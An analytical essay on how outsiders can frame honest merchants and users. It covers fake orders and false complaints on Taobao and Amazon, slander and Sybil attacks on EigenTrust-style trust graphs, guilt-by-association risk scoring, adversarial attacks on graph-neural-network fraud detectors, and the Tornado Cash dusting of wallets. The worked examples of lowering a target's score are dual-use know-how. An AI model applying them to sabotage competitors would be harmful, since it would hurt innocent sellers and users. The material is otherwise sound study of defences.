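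To keep such people from going free, Zhou proposed a separate offence of obstructing business in *刑法軟性解釋的限制與增設妨害業務罪* (2019). Sun Daocui's *从传统犯罪到网络犯罪* (2023) explains that Japan already has one. Article 233 of Japan's penal code provides for up to three years in prison for obstructing somebody's business by spreading false rumours or by deceit, which covers framing much more easily. Sun also notes that China's market regulator included "reverse" fake orders, meaning those aimed at a competitor, in draft rules on online unfair competition in 2021. A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect on 15 October 2025, as the comparison in Wei's *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (2025) shows.

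Wang Qiang also questions whether the fake orders caused the loss, since the shop lost money when Taobao lowered its rank. This seems to me a weak defence of Dong, because the orders would hurt the shop by getting Taobao to penalise it. Wang Qiang's related complaint about Taobao is harder to dismiss. He argues that the platform profits from its marketplace and is responsible for policing it, and that treating the matter as a crime greatly reduces that responsibility. Convicting the framer also doesn't help the platform tell the next framed shop from one that cheated.

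### The umbrella seller

The attack on the umbrella shop began in April 2023, when the owner, whom 浙江法治报 calls Song Changqing, sold more than 300 umbrellas in a few hours. Buyers began demanding refunds the next day, so he went to the warehouse to look for a fault but found none. When the bad reviews came, he contacted one of the buyers, who told him somebody had asked them to do it. He assumed he was dealing with extortionists, but nobody asked for money.

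Two more waves followed within about two months. Most of the refund requests now came after dispatch, so Song also lost the postage and packaging. Some of the people requesting refunds never sent the umbrellas back. The shop's turnover fell by a million yuan in a month, and its profit by well over 100,000. To win back first place in the category, Song cut his price as far as he could and relied on good reviews from real buyers.

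The attackers would have paid about 12,800 yuan for 1,600 orders at 8 yuan each, since the refunds returned the purchase price. Song lost at least eight times that in profit. The attackers' true cost was probably somewhat different because the company's own customer-service staff also worked on the attacks.

The motive was partly revenge. The company, an online retailer in Wenzhou with more than a thousand employees, had paid its staff badly and lost many of them. Former employees ran most of the products that then took first place from its own, and Chen, the second-in-command, agreed with the owner to go after them. The company therefore chose its victims by whom they employed. Song had hired one of the former employees, who turned an automatic umbrella into a bestseller. Police took measures against 17 suspects, including Chen, on suspicion of the same offence as in the Taobao case. The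 newspaper's account, from March 2024, comes from the police and the victim and predates any verdict.

This may not be a case of framing, because the newspaper mentions no finding by the platform that Song had faked his sales. Refunds, bad reviews and the ordinary ranking of products may have caused all the damage, without any fraud detector being involved. The case shows that an outsider can do a lot of damage with real orders, but the Taobao case is better evidence that an outsider can turn an anti-fraud penalty against someone.

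Police found the Wenzhou company by tracing the money. Taobao lacked this evidence when it punished Dong's competitor, and a marketplace may be unable to get it if the organiser pays the buyers through another service. A marketplace can still look for buyers who order from many competing shops and return everything. The Wenzhou group attacked so many merchants that its orders should have left a pattern in the buyers' order histories that no single merchant could see.

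### What Amazon sellers reported in 2026

In August 2026, PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, described two complaints that outsiders were getting Amazon to act against honest sellers. One came from a seller on Amazon's British marketplace, who posted anonymously on Amazon's seller forum around late July. The other was a LinkedIn post by Sebastian Joseph, chief executive of Retail-Outsource, which manages Amazon accounts for sellers.

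The British seller blamed a competitor whose prices he had been undercutting. He said a few buyer accounts placed orders, demanded refunds, left one-star feedback and then claimed that his goods were counterfeit. Amazon took down the product's listing but restored it a few days later, after he sent invoices. The same accounts then placed more orders, cancelled them within hours and still left one-star feedback. Three days after restoring the listing, Amazon suspended his whole account, again citing the counterfeit complaint. He sent the invoices a second time. Amazon cleared the product but kept the account suspended and told him to wait 72 hours.

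He also noticed that the buyer accounts' orders went to several addresses, and he thought the competitor might be using the goods to supply its own customers. If so, the competitor would have recovered part of the attack's cost.

Much less is documented. The forum post exists, and an Amazon representative replied, asking for the number of any earlier report about the buyers and for the original suspension notice. The seller said he had spent hours collecting evidence of links between the competitor and the buyer accounts and had sent it to Amazon's managers in Britain, but had received no reply. Nobody outside the dispute has published proof that the competitor controlled those accounts.

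Amazon's representative offered another explanation for the suspension. Invoices may prove that goods are genuine, but some brands also require sellers to have written permission, and Amazon may keep an account under review until it has checked for that permission. The seller's explanation and Amazon's could both be true. A false counterfeit complaint could lead Amazon to examine a seller's papers and find a real gap, so the competitor would only have needed to start the review. PPC Land found no record of how the case ended.

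The reply does show a weakness in how Amazon handles such cases. The representative reported having "almost zero ability to assist with buyer related situations" because of limited access to information, and so couldn't look into the accounts that the suspended seller blamed. Amazon probably knows more about who placed the orders than Taobao could learn about who paid Dong's helper, but that is of little use to a seller if the people deciding on the suspension don't get the information.

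Joseph made the broader claim that bad actors knew which words in a review would make Amazon's software suppress a product, without a person checking whether the complaint made sense. By suppression, he meant that a sudden group of vague, negative reviews made a sound listing unavailable. His firm works with many sellers and may well have seen this happen. But he inferred the cause from the outcome, and Amazon has published nothing that confirms it. A real safety problem could also lead to a sudden run of bad reviews and then a suspension. Telling the two explanations apart would require Amazon's internal records or a controlled test.

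The British seller's case also doesn't add to Joseph's evidence, because it involved counterfeit complaints and feedback on orders, whereas Joseph was writing about product reviews. PPC Land lists three related forum threads, including one about suspected sabotage through fake reviews that had drawn 13 replies, but notes that "four threads is not a dataset". The reports are a good reason for Amazon to investigate, but they are much weaker evidence than the Taobao convictions and don't show how often competitors succeed.

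### Clicks, links and forged traffic

The same mistake could occur wherever an activity normally benefits the party that receives it. A website that earns money for each click on an advertisement has a reason to click on the ads it displays. If the advertising company closes the accounts of sites with many false clicks, an outsider could get a competitor removed by clicking on the ads on its site. Links can also benefit a site by raising its pages in search results. If a search engine punished every site that suspicious pages linked to, somebody could create such links to a rival's site.

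Advertising companies have spent about two decades building ways to detect false traffic, and the industry gives refunds for it, according to PPC Land. The publication contrasts this with marketplaces, where merchants bear all the harm from false feedback. The comparison slightly overstates the protection in advertising, because refunds go to the advertisers who paid for the clicks and don't help an innocent website suspected of producing them.

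The 2024 attack on Tor worked differently. The port scans didn't benefit the Tor relays, and the automated systems that sent the abuse complaints did try to identify who ran the scans, but they failed because they relied on the forged return addresses. Identifying who is responsible therefore protects against framing only if outsiders can't easily fake the evidence.

An internet provider can discover the mistake more easily than Taobao could. The provider carries the relay's traffic, so before disconnecting anyone it can check whether the scans came from its own network. The fake orders on Taobao really did arrive at the accused shop, so a closer look at the shop's records would only have confirmed that they existed.

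## Can a trust graph be used to lower someone else's score?

Fake orders and invented complaints can hurt a shop because the platform counts evidence from strangers. A system that scores people using a trust graph can ignore strangers, so accusing the target may have no effect. An attacker can still hurt the target by changing what the graph shows about everyone else. Some systems accept accusations so that people can warn others about a cheat.

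### How links become a score

PageRank, which Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, models a person who follows links at random and now and then jumps to a fresh starting page. A page's score is the share of time this person spends on it, so links from often-visited pages count for more. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, adapted the idea to file-sharing networks, where some users answered almost any request with a fake file. After each download the recipient rates the supplier, and EigenTrust treats a good record as a link. It calculates each account's score t with this formula:

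t(i) = (1 − a) × Σ c(j, i) × t(j) + a × p(i)

The sum runs over all accounts j, and c(j, i) is the share of j's endorsements that goes to i. At each step, the random walk jumps to a new starting account with probability a, and p(i) is the chance that a jump lands on i. Accounts with a positive p, perhaps the network's founders, are pre-trusted. PageRank divides a page's vote equally among its links, while EigenTrust divides an account's vote according to how many more good than bad transactions it has had with each supplier. The scores add up to 1, so each is a share of a fixed total.

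Suppose four people trade on a small marketplace, and Mark wants to hurt Tom. Ella has had three good transactions with Tom and two with Rita, so three-fifths of her vote goes to Tom and two-fifths to Rita. Tom, Rita and Mark have each endorsed only Ella, and nobody has endorsed Mark. To keep the arithmetic short, let a be 1/2 and let the walk start with any of the four equally often. Everyone then gets 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 before any endorsements count. Using initials for the scores:

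- M = 1/8
- T = 1/8 + 1/2 × 3/5 × E
- R = 1/8 + 1/2 × 2/5 × E
- E = 1/8 + 1/2 × (M + T + R)

Substituting the first three equations into the fourth gives E = 5/16 + E/4, so E is 5/12, or 41.7 percent. Tom has 25 percent, Rita 20.8 percent and Mark 12.5 percent.

Software reaches the same answer by applying the formula repeatedly. If everyone starts with 25 percent, Tom has 20 percent after one round and 27.5 after two, and his score then settles at 25. Kamvar and colleagues found that scores in a simulated network of 1,000 accounts settled in fewer than ten rounds.

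### Why an accusation changes nothing

EigenTrust calculates the share c from each account's past transactions:

c(j, i) = max(s(j, i), 0) / Σ max(s(j, k), 0)

Here s(j, i), j's balance with i, is the number of satisfactory transactions j has had with i minus the number of unsatisfactory ones, and the sum runs over all accounts k. The formula replaces any negative balance with zero. Mark has never dealt with Tom, so his balance with Tom is zero. If Mark files a thousand complaints, the balance falls to −1,000, which counts as zero, and Tom keeps his 25 percent.

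Only people who already endorse Tom can lower his score by complaining. If Ella has two bad transactions with Tom, her balance with him falls from three to one. His share of her vote then falls from three-fifths to a third, and his score falls to 19.4 percent.

Kamvar and colleagues divide each account's ratings by their total to stop a malicious account from giving its friends arbitrarily high values and honest users arbitrarily low ones. As a result, nobody can distribute more influence than their own score gives them.

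This protection also makes the system ignore honest warnings. *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) gives the example of a buyer who has had 1,000 transactions with each of three sellers. In one version, she has given Bob 1 positive rating, Charlie 9, and David 900 negative ones, with all other ratings neutral. In the other, she has given Bob 100 positive ratings, Charlie 900, and David 200 positive and 200 negative. In both versions, EigenTrust gives a tenth of her vote to Bob, nine-tenths to Charlie and none to David. It can't distinguish a seller she rated negatively 900 times from one with a mixed record, or either of them from a stranger.

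### What an attacker can do with endorsements alone

Mark can still open accounts and choose whom to endorse. The table shows what happens to everyone's score, in percent, if he makes one of four changes to the original marketplace.

| Change | Ella | Tom | Rita | Mark | Tom's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 25.0 | 20.8 | 12.5 | 2nd |
| Mark opens two accounts that endorse nobody | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 2nd |
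| Mark opens two accounts that endorse Rita | 33.3 | 18.3 | 23.3 | 8.3 | 3rd |
| Mark endorses Rita instead of Ella | 37.5 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 12.5 | 3rd |
| Mark earns half of Ella's endorsements | 41.7 | 18.8 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 3rd |

The idle accounts in the second row cause dilution. The walk now sometimes starts with them, so everyone else gets a smaller share of the total. In this marketplace, N idle accounts multiply every existing score by 8/(8 + N), so eight of them would halve Tom's score. His rank doesn't change, because every existing score falls by the same proportion.

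Dilution therefore does harm mainly when a system compares scores with a fixed cut-off. Kamvar and colleagues proposed that users download either from the supplier with the highest score or from one picked at random, with probability proportional to its score. Neither method would put Tom at a disadvantage to Rita after a dilution attack.

Displacement means lifting a rival above the target, as in the third row. It lowers Tom's rank, but his score may fall only a little. If the two idle accounts endorse Rita instead, Tom's score falls by less than two percentage points, but he drops behind her. Part of Rita's gain flows back to him, because she endorses Ella, who endorses him.

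Loss of support means lowering the scores of the people who endorse the target. When Mark moves his endorsement from Ella to Rita, Ella's score falls by 4.2 points, and Tom loses 1.25 because three-tenths of her score reaches him. That loss alone would have left Tom in second place, since Rita would have fallen to 20 percent without Mark's endorsement. He drops to third because Mark's endorsement also raises Rita's score. Loss of support always lowers the target's score, but it changes the target's rank only if the loss is large enough or somebody else rises.

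The last row shows another way to take support from Tom. Mark gives Ella five good transactions, so half of her vote now goes to him. Ella's own score stays the same, but Tom receives half as much of it as before. He loses about six points, nearly as many as when the two accounts endorse Rita, and Mark needs no fake account or false statement. The graph alone can't show whether Mark is a saboteur or simply a good supplier, and in most cases the system should reward him.

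All of this assumes that the walk can start with anyone. If it can start only with Ella, the one pre-trusted account, the scores become 66.7 percent for Ella, 20 percent for Tom, 13.3 percent for Rita and zero for Mark. Mark can open a thousand accounts and endorse whomever he likes without changing any score, because no endorsement leads to him. To change the scores, he first needs an attack edge, which is a link from an honest participant to an account he controls. If he gets half of Ella's vote, Tom's score halves to 10 percent. If Mark then endorses Rita instead of Ella, Rita's score rises to 13.8 percent and Tom's falls to 9.2 percent.

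A short list of pre-trusted accounts stops idle accounts from having any effect, but it concentrates power in the accounts on the list. Kamvar and colleagues warn that none of these should belong to a malicious group. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) simulated what happens if one does. Sybil identities created by a pre-trusted member scored about nine times as high as those created by anyone else.

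Traupman also tested how far an attacker can raise its own score in a larger market. In the most effective attack, each Sybil and the attacker endorsed each other, so a walk that reached the attacker kept returning to it. He averaged the results of 100 attackers over ten simulations. One Sybil raised the attacker's score measurably, and 50 Sybils more than doubled it. In another version, the Sybils endorsed nobody, which sent the walk back to the start before it could visit other accounts and lowered the attacker's score.

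Kamvar and colleagues reported that EigenTrust reduced fake downloads even when 70 percent of users conspired. Traupman calls their evaluation of collusion flawed, but Traupman's simulations and theirs measured different things, so an attacker's score could double while most downloads stayed genuine.

Neither measured the loss to a chosen victim. The scores add up to 1, so whatever the attacker gains others must lose, but in a large network that loss is spread over many accounts. Any one target probably loses little unless the attacker sends the gain to that target's closest rival.

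### When links can be negative

A random walk can't follow a link a negative number of times, so a designer who wants complaints to count has to change the formula. The designer then has to decide who may complain and how much each complaint weighs. If anyone can complain, an attacker only needs accounts, but if only trading partners can, the attacker has to trade, as the umbrella shop's attackers did. Equal weights favour whoever has the most accounts, while weighting by the complainer's reputation favours an attacker who behaves well for a while first.

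If a system gave cheats negative scores and multiplied their ratings by those scores, a cheat's complaint would count as praise, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Mark could then build up a terrible reputation on purpose and lower Tom's score by praising him. It is safer to give a distrusted account's complaints little or no weight, and never to reverse their meaning.

Simone and colleagues follow that principle. They convert all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 1/2 is neutral, and calculate reputations as follows:

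r(x) = (1 − α) × s(x) + α × Σ (r(y) / ℓ) × A(x, y)

A(x, y) is user y's overall rating of user x, and ℓ is the sum of all reputations, so each opinion counts in proportion to its holder's reputation. The starting value s(x) is the operator's own judgement of x, and α sets how much weight users' ratings have relative to it. Negative ratings now affect the result. In the example of the three sellers, the buyer's rating of David is 0.05 in the version with 900 complaints and 0.5 in the other.

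A small change in one user's ratings provably affects the target in proportion to that user's own reputation, so an attacker can do more damage by first earning a good reputation. A single accuser among many users still has little effect. If 100 users have equal reputations, α is 0.9, and one of them cuts a rating of the target from 0.6 to 0, the target's reputation falls by about 0.005.

Simone and colleagues simulated a slander attack in a marketplace of 100 users. They gave each user a hidden level of trustworthiness, based 30 percent of all possible ratings on these levels with some noise, and left the rest neutral. One attacker then gave the target the worst possible rating. The attacker also rated everyone else, giving 1 to users who thought badly of the target and 0 to all others, to strengthen the target's critics and weaken its supporters.

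The attack on the target moved its reputation roughly ten times as much as a comparable attempt at self-promotion moved the attacker's own. In separate tests of the two parts of the slander, rating the target directly had about ten times the effect of rating other people. The first gap probably has the same cause as the second, since users can't rate themselves and can promote themselves only indirectly, through the people who rate them. The first gap is also somewhat inflated because the self-promotion runs had 200 users, which roughly halves each user's influence.

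Choosing more pre-trusted users reduced the effect of slander as long as the attacker wasn't one of them. If the operator gave everyone the same starting value, raising it made almost no difference, because the slanderer's opinion gained weight along with everyone else's. The same measures also helped against self-promotion. The authors recommend more pre-trusted users, whereas Kamvar and colleagues recommended very few. A larger group gives each member less power but is more likely to include a slanderer.

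The indirect part of the attack should be easy for a platform to notice in practice. Most users had never dealt with the target, so their rating of it was neutral, and the attacker's rule gave all of them a 0, the worst possible rating. If a system accepts ratings only after a transaction, the attacker would also have to trade with dozens of people to gain a small extra effect, while the direct accusation needs one transaction.

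Adding fake accounts (Sybils) changed the result much more. The experiment started with 200 honest users and added fake accounts that rated the target 0 and each other 1. When there were as many fake accounts as honest ones, the target kept about 40 percent of its reputation. Each added account did the most damage until the fakes numbered about 60 percent of the honest users. Raising the number of pre-trusted users from 10 to 50 and then to 100 helped only a little. Giving less weight to users' ratings helped more, but it also gives more weight to the operator's own judgement, including its mistakes.

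Simone and colleagues point out that the attacker needed a very large number of accounts. The number was large relative to the market, but 200 accounts are not many if opening them is free. The formula can also give a newly opened Sybil account more influence than an honest trader, because honest users who have never met it rate it as neutral by default and its fellow Sybils rate it 1. In EigenTrust, a stranger's default rating is zero, so an unconnected Sybil has no influence unless it is among the starting accounts.

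A user can also lower someone else's score without complaining about them, by exaggerating their own contribution. BarterCast, a scoring method in the file-sharing program Tribler, gives users credit for data they supply and counts what they receive against them. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) describes two users, j and k, who have each exchanged five units in both directions with a third user, i, and two units in both directions with each other. Both have a score of zero from i's point of view. User j then falsely reports having supplied k with five units instead of two. BarterCast uses the larger figure when two reports conflict, and it counts the extra units as supplied by j and received by k, so j's score rises to 3 and k's falls to −3.

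A proposed remedy, Drop-Edge, disregards anything a user reports while that user is competing for the same service, so nobody can gain an advantage by lying about a competitor or about themselves. Little information is lost in a large network. With 50 competitors among 100,000 users, the expected total is more than 99.95 percent of what it would be if the system used every honest report. However, the rule does not stop an extortionist who isn't competing for anything, and a competitor can have a Sybil make the report instead.

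### What the Sybil-proofness theorems cover

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric scoring rule can make fake accounts useless. A symmetric rule depends only on the pattern of links, not on who is who. Tang (2008) sketches the proof in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*. An attacker who isn't already at the top copies the whole graph with fake accounts and joins the copy to the original at the attacker's own account. Since the two halves have the same pattern of links, the copy of the top account gets the same score as the original, and the attacker controls that copy.

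In the small marketplace, Mark creates fake copies of Ella, Tom and Rita with the same endorsements, then endorses both Ella and her copy. Ella and her copy now score 21.4 percent each, so Mark controls an account that shares first place. Tom's score drops from 25 percent to 13.6 percent, and he falls from second place to joint third with his copy.

The theorem guarantees that Mark can get a high-scoring account, but not that this will lower Tom's score. Tom's score falls because PageRank scores add up to a fixed total. If the system counted endorsers instead, Ella's copy would still tie with her, but Tom's score would stay at 1.

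Traupman also considers EigenTrust symmetric because everyone sees the same scores. But the copying argument does not work directly if Ella is on a fixed list of pre-trusted accounts, because her copy is not on it. Even so, his simulations show that EigenTrust isn't Sybil-proof.

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from a particular viewer are Sybil-proof. A simple example scores people by how few links separate them from the viewer. Any path to a Sybil runs through its creator, so the Sybil is further away than the creator, however many accounts the attacker opens. Scores that depend on how much trust can flow through the graph, or on how soon a random walk reaches an account, use the same idea.

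Such a rule also limits slander, although it wasn't designed for that. Mark can lengthen the path from a viewer to Tom only by removing one of his own links, and only if the viewer has no other route that is equally short. His Sybils can't lengthen it. He can still shorten the path to Rita by endorsing her, so displacement remains possible if he is close to the viewer.

Tang distinguishes two guarantees. In a value-strategyproof system, nobody can raise their own score by manipulation. In a rank-strategyproof system, nobody can use manipulation to overtake a higher-ranked participant. The value guarantee does not stop people from lowering someone else's score. For example, if a system scores each person by the number of complaints against them, nobody can improve their own score by adding accounts or complaints, but anybody can ruin another person's score by filing complaints against them.

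A rank guarantee gives more protection, because an attacker can overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. But like the simulated attacks on hotels, it covers only the attacker's own rank. Mark could push Tom below Rita without moving up himself, and an extortionist might not have an account in the ranking at all.

Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, extended the impossibility to some scores that differ from viewer to viewer. They studied systems such as BarterCast, which count work done and received, and imposed these conditions:

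- Idle accounts don't affect anyone's score.
- Accounts in the same position get the same score, whatever their names.
- Nobody can profit from a false report.
- One good report from a trusted user can be enough to lift a stranger above the default score.

Their proof starts with an honest stranger who does some work for j. User i trusts j's report of this work, so i agrees to work for the stranger. Then j creates a Sybil and makes the same report about it. The rule can't distinguish the Sybil from the honest stranger, so i works for the Sybil too. When its credit runs out, j creates another Sybil.

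This paper's definition of a successful attack includes lowering other people's scores so that the attacker gets served instead. However, its proof uses a Sybil that gains credit, so it shows only that self-promotion is unavoidable under those conditions. The paper also describes a defence against self-promotion that doesn't necessarily protect a target. It recalculates every score after removing each possible group of up to K accounts and keeps the lowest result. This removes boosts from K or fewer Sybils, but if Sybils have lowered a target's score, the lowest result includes their reports. An honest account with only a few endorsers can also lose them all in one of the recalculations.

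Ten years later, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a gap in the proof. Seuken and Parkes had not counted the real work j must first do for i, without which i would have no reason to believe j's reports. Once that work is counted, the attack in the proof no longer brings an unlimited return. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

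Stannat and colleagues restored the impossibility by adding the condition that a new Sybil doesn't reduce the scores of the attacker's existing ones. The attacker can then use a single piece of honest work to support any number of Sybils, and the return has no limit. Their definition of profit adds up the scores of all the attacker's accounts. Some flow-based rules fail this test even though they pass Cheng and Friedman's, which checks only whether any single Sybil scores too high.

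The 2021 paper also gives conditions under which the return stays limited. One is that several Sybils behind the same account must not score more in total than one Sybil would alone. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that this gives some honest users less than they deserve. It can also help a slanderer, because the rule applies to honest endorsers as well. If Ella endorses Tom and then gives nine of Mark's accounts equal endorsements, all ten have to share the score Tom would have had alone. Mark can therefore lower Tom's score by getting Ella to endorse his accounts. The paper's profit measure includes the attacker's scores but not the victim's losses.

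Seuken and Parkes offer one condition that does cover slander. It limits how far an account can raise or lower anyone else's score through false reports, based on how much real work the account has done. An account that has done no work can't change any score. Slander then requires work, but it is still possible. In their example, j creates a Sybil that does some work for i and then falsely reports that a competitor, k, has consumed a lot of its work. User k's score falls, and i serves j instead. Being served uses up j's credit, so j soon has to do more work to attack again. A slanderer who only wants k to be turned away doesn't need to be served, and so keeps that credit.

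## Can innocent accounts be marked down by association?

A trust graph passes good reputation along its links, so an attacker needs endorsements from people whom others already respect. Many fraud detectors use the same kind of network to pass on suspicion. They raise an account's risk score when it is linked to accounts they judge bad, which is called guilt by association. An attacker can exploit this by linking the target to accounts that nobody respects, and the worse those accounts look, the more the links raise the target's risk score.

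Investigators have good reason to look at an account's connections, since fraudsters operate in rings and share devices, payment cards and addresses. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey of software that learns from networks, therefore describes fraud as a pattern of connections that can't be seen in any single account.

### How risk spreads along links

A simple detector gives each account a prior, which is the risk that its own record suggests, and mixes in the average risk of its neighbours, the accounts directly linked to it:

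risk = (1 − α) × prior + α × mean risk of neighbours

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. Suppose α is 0.8, and Tom from the small marketplace has a prior of 0.05 and eight trading partners who each have a risk of 0.05. His risk is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.05.

Mark now pays Tom small sums from two accounts, each with a risk of 0.95. The mean risk of Tom's ten neighbours rises to (8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.95)/10 = 0.23, and his own risk rises to 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.23, or about 0.19. With 14 such payments, each from a different account, his risk reaches 0.51. If the platform suspends accounts with a risk above 0.5, it suspends Tom even though his own conduct hasn't changed.

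If Tom has n ordinary neighbours and Mark adds k bad ones, the same calculation gives Tom a risk of 0.05 + 0.72 × k/(n + k). As with star ratings, targets with a short history are easier to hurt.

| Ordinary neighbours | Risk after two bad links | Bad links needed to pass 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 14 |
| 80 | 0.07 | 134 |

In these figures, the neighbours' scores are fixed. Some systems recalculate all scores in rounds, as EigenTrust does, and there Tom's good record also lowers the risk scores of Mark's accounts. If those accounts have a prior of 0.95 and no links except the one to Tom, 14 of them raise his risk only to about 0.20, and no number of them can raise it above 0.45. This safeguard is weak because accounts in a real fraud ring mostly have risky neighbours and so keep their high scores, and a detector may also hold the scores of confirmed fraudsters constant.

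Averaging also protects Tom. If the detector used his riskiest neighbour instead of the average, a single link would raise his risk to 0.77, however many honest partners he had.

Counting only the links that Tom created removes the effect. He chose to deal with his eight partners but had no say in Mark's payments, so his risk stays at 0.05 however many arrive. But if he sends the first two payments back, he creates links to both accounts, and his risk rises to 0.19. The rule also makes investigators' work harder, because someone who collects stolen money for a gang starts by receiving payments from bad accounts too.

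Some networks have a similar protection built in. In *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) point out that a fake account can send friend requests, but the recipient decides whether to accept them. They use this to explain why fake accounts struggle to look well connected, but the recipient's choice also stops them from attaching themselves to a target.

### Detectors that learn from links

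A graph neural network (GNN) replaces the fixed formula with one learned from past cases. Each account starts as a list of numbers, such as its age and its number of orders. In each round, the network combines an account's numbers with a summary of its neighbours' numbers, using weights fitted during training to accounts whose status is known. After two rounds, the result reflects accounts up to two links away. The network then converts this result into a probability for each label, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate".

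The formula made it possible to calculate how many bad links would get Tom marked down. Nobody can do this on paper for the network, because its weights come from training, so researchers have to attack it and see what happens.

*Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018) did this with a standard type of GNN. Earlier attacks altered existing accounts and links, which would require a real attacker to log in as other users. The 2018 attack only added new nodes, the equivalent of opening fake accounts. It changed the label of a chosen node or group of nodes in more than 70 percent of attempts. A separate attack on the whole network reduced the GNN's accuracy to below 10 percent.

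The test networks, Cora and Citeseer, consist of scientific papers linked by citations, and the graph neural network had to guess each paper's subject. An outsider could change the label it gave somebody else's node, which is what framing requires. But getting a paper assigned to the wrong subject is very different from getting an honest shop labelled as a fraud.

Researchers tested attacks on real fraud detectors only later. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) describe *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* as the first study of its kind. They simulated gangs that posted spam reviews, spread fake news or cheated medical insurers, then added new accounts to make their members look innocent. The attacker couldn't see inside the detector but knew the network and some of the labels, and practised on a substitute model. Their attack, MonTi, designs all the new accounts and links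 at once, and it beat earlier methods on five real-world networks.

MonTi searches for accounts and links to add, within a fixed budget, so that as few targets as possible keep their correct label. Every target in the study was a fraudster, so a mislabeled target was one that passed as innocent. The same search could be run on innocent accounts to try to get them labeled as fraudsters, but Choi and colleagues didn't test this.

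Their success rates may not carry over. Fraudsters often connect to honest accounts as camouflage, and Choi and colleagues note that ordinary GNNs then fail to detect them. Specialised detectors are trained to choose which neighbours to take into account. One trained on fraudsters who seek out honest accounts might discount such links when it scores the honest accounts too. On the other hand, designers often adjust detectors to compensate for the rarity of fraud, which could make false accusations easier. Only tests with innocent targets could settle this, and such tests are scarce. Research has concentrated on evasion, which Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe as an arms race between detectors and people who disguise fake accounts.

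An attacker may be able to harm an account without changing its label. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing links can make a graph neural network much more or less confident in its answer while the answer stays the same. In its example, a fraudster connects to both honest and fraudulent users, and their fraud score falls from 99 to 60 percent, which is too low for automatic action. Similarly, if a platform's confidence that an honest seller is legitimate fell from 99 to 60 percent, the seller could end up waiting for a manual review, even though the label was still correct and the platform's measured accuracy had not changed.

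Dang and colleagues also found that many of their first attempts failed before they had changed a single link, mostly where the GNN's confidence was around 0.55. Their rules forbade altering the label, and in those cases even one change would have altered it. With two labels, a confidence of 0.55 leaves a gap of only 0.10 between them, so any link that shifts the balance by more than that changes the label. Somebody trying to frame an account would want the label to change. This suggests that accounts already near the boundary are much easier to frame than accounts with a clean record.

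However, the experiments show the worst case, because the attacker knew the whole model and could add or remove links anywhere in the network. Mark can't see a bank's model or delete the payments between Tom and his customers.

A successful framing could also affect later decisions. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan criticise studies that treat every deleted account as fake, because people close real accounts for many reasons. A platform that trains a detector on its own past closures has the same problem. If it wrongly closes Tom's account, the detector is trained on his links as an example of fraud.

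### Dirty money that nobody asked for

Cryptocurrencies offer better evidence than these experiments because anyone who knows a wallet's address can send money to it, and the owner can't refuse. The payments are public, so exchanges and other services can trace stolen coins through them, a method known as taint analysis. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) compares three tracing rules. Suppose a Bitcoin wallet holds 10 clean coins, receives 0.1 stolen coins, and then spends everything in one payment.

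- Under the poison rule, all 10.1 coins become tainted.
- Under the haircut rule, every coin that leaves is about 1 percent tainted.
- Under the first-in, first-out rule, the first 10 coins to leave are clean and the last 0.1 are stolen.

Under the poison rule, a saboteur can spoil 101 times as much money as they send. Under the haircut rule, the total amount of taint stays constant but spreads over more and more transactions and addresses as coins mix. A service that rejects any trace of taint would therefore reject the same coins under either rule.

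*Taint analysis of the Bitcoin network* (2019) warns that criminals could deliberately send tainted coins to unrelated people to spoil their holdings. Bitcoin owners can prevent this by never spending the suspicious coins together with their own. The paper proposes a risk score called TaintRank, which uses an address's history and its dealings with others, but advises against harsh action on the score alone. An exchange could ask for further verification instead.

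In August 2022 somebody tested how real services would react. Tornado Cash mixes many users' deposits of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, to hide where the money came from. On 8 August the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) prohibited Americans from dealing with it, alleging that North Korean hackers used it to launder money. The next day an anonymous user sent ether from Tornado Cash to a series of well-known wallets. CoinDesk's *Someone Is Trolling Celebs by Sending ETH From Tornado Cash* (2022) names the television host Jimmy Fallon, the clothing brand Puma and a wallet that collected donations for Ukraine among the recipients, and treats the payments as a joke at the expense of the sanctions.

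More than 600 wallets received such payments, according to the analytics firm PeckShield. CoinDesk puts the amount at 0.1 ether each, while Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* gives 0.01, worth $19.25 at the time. The larger figure is more likely, since Tornado Cash pays out fixed sums, typically of 0.1 ether or more. At Blockworks' exchange rate, the prank would have cost about $190 per wallet and $115,000 in all, a large sum for a "dust" attack.

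By the weekend, some recipients could no longer use the websites of financial services built on Ethereum. Justin Sun, founder of the cryptocurrency Tron, posted a screenshot of the lending service Aave refusing his wallet because of its association with blocked activities. The exchanges Uniswap and Balancer reportedly blocked recipients too. According to Kitco's *Tornado Cash saga escalates as popular influencers get banned* (2022), many services had rushed to screen out users connected with Tornado Cash in the days after the sanctions, so one payment could shut somebody out of several of them.

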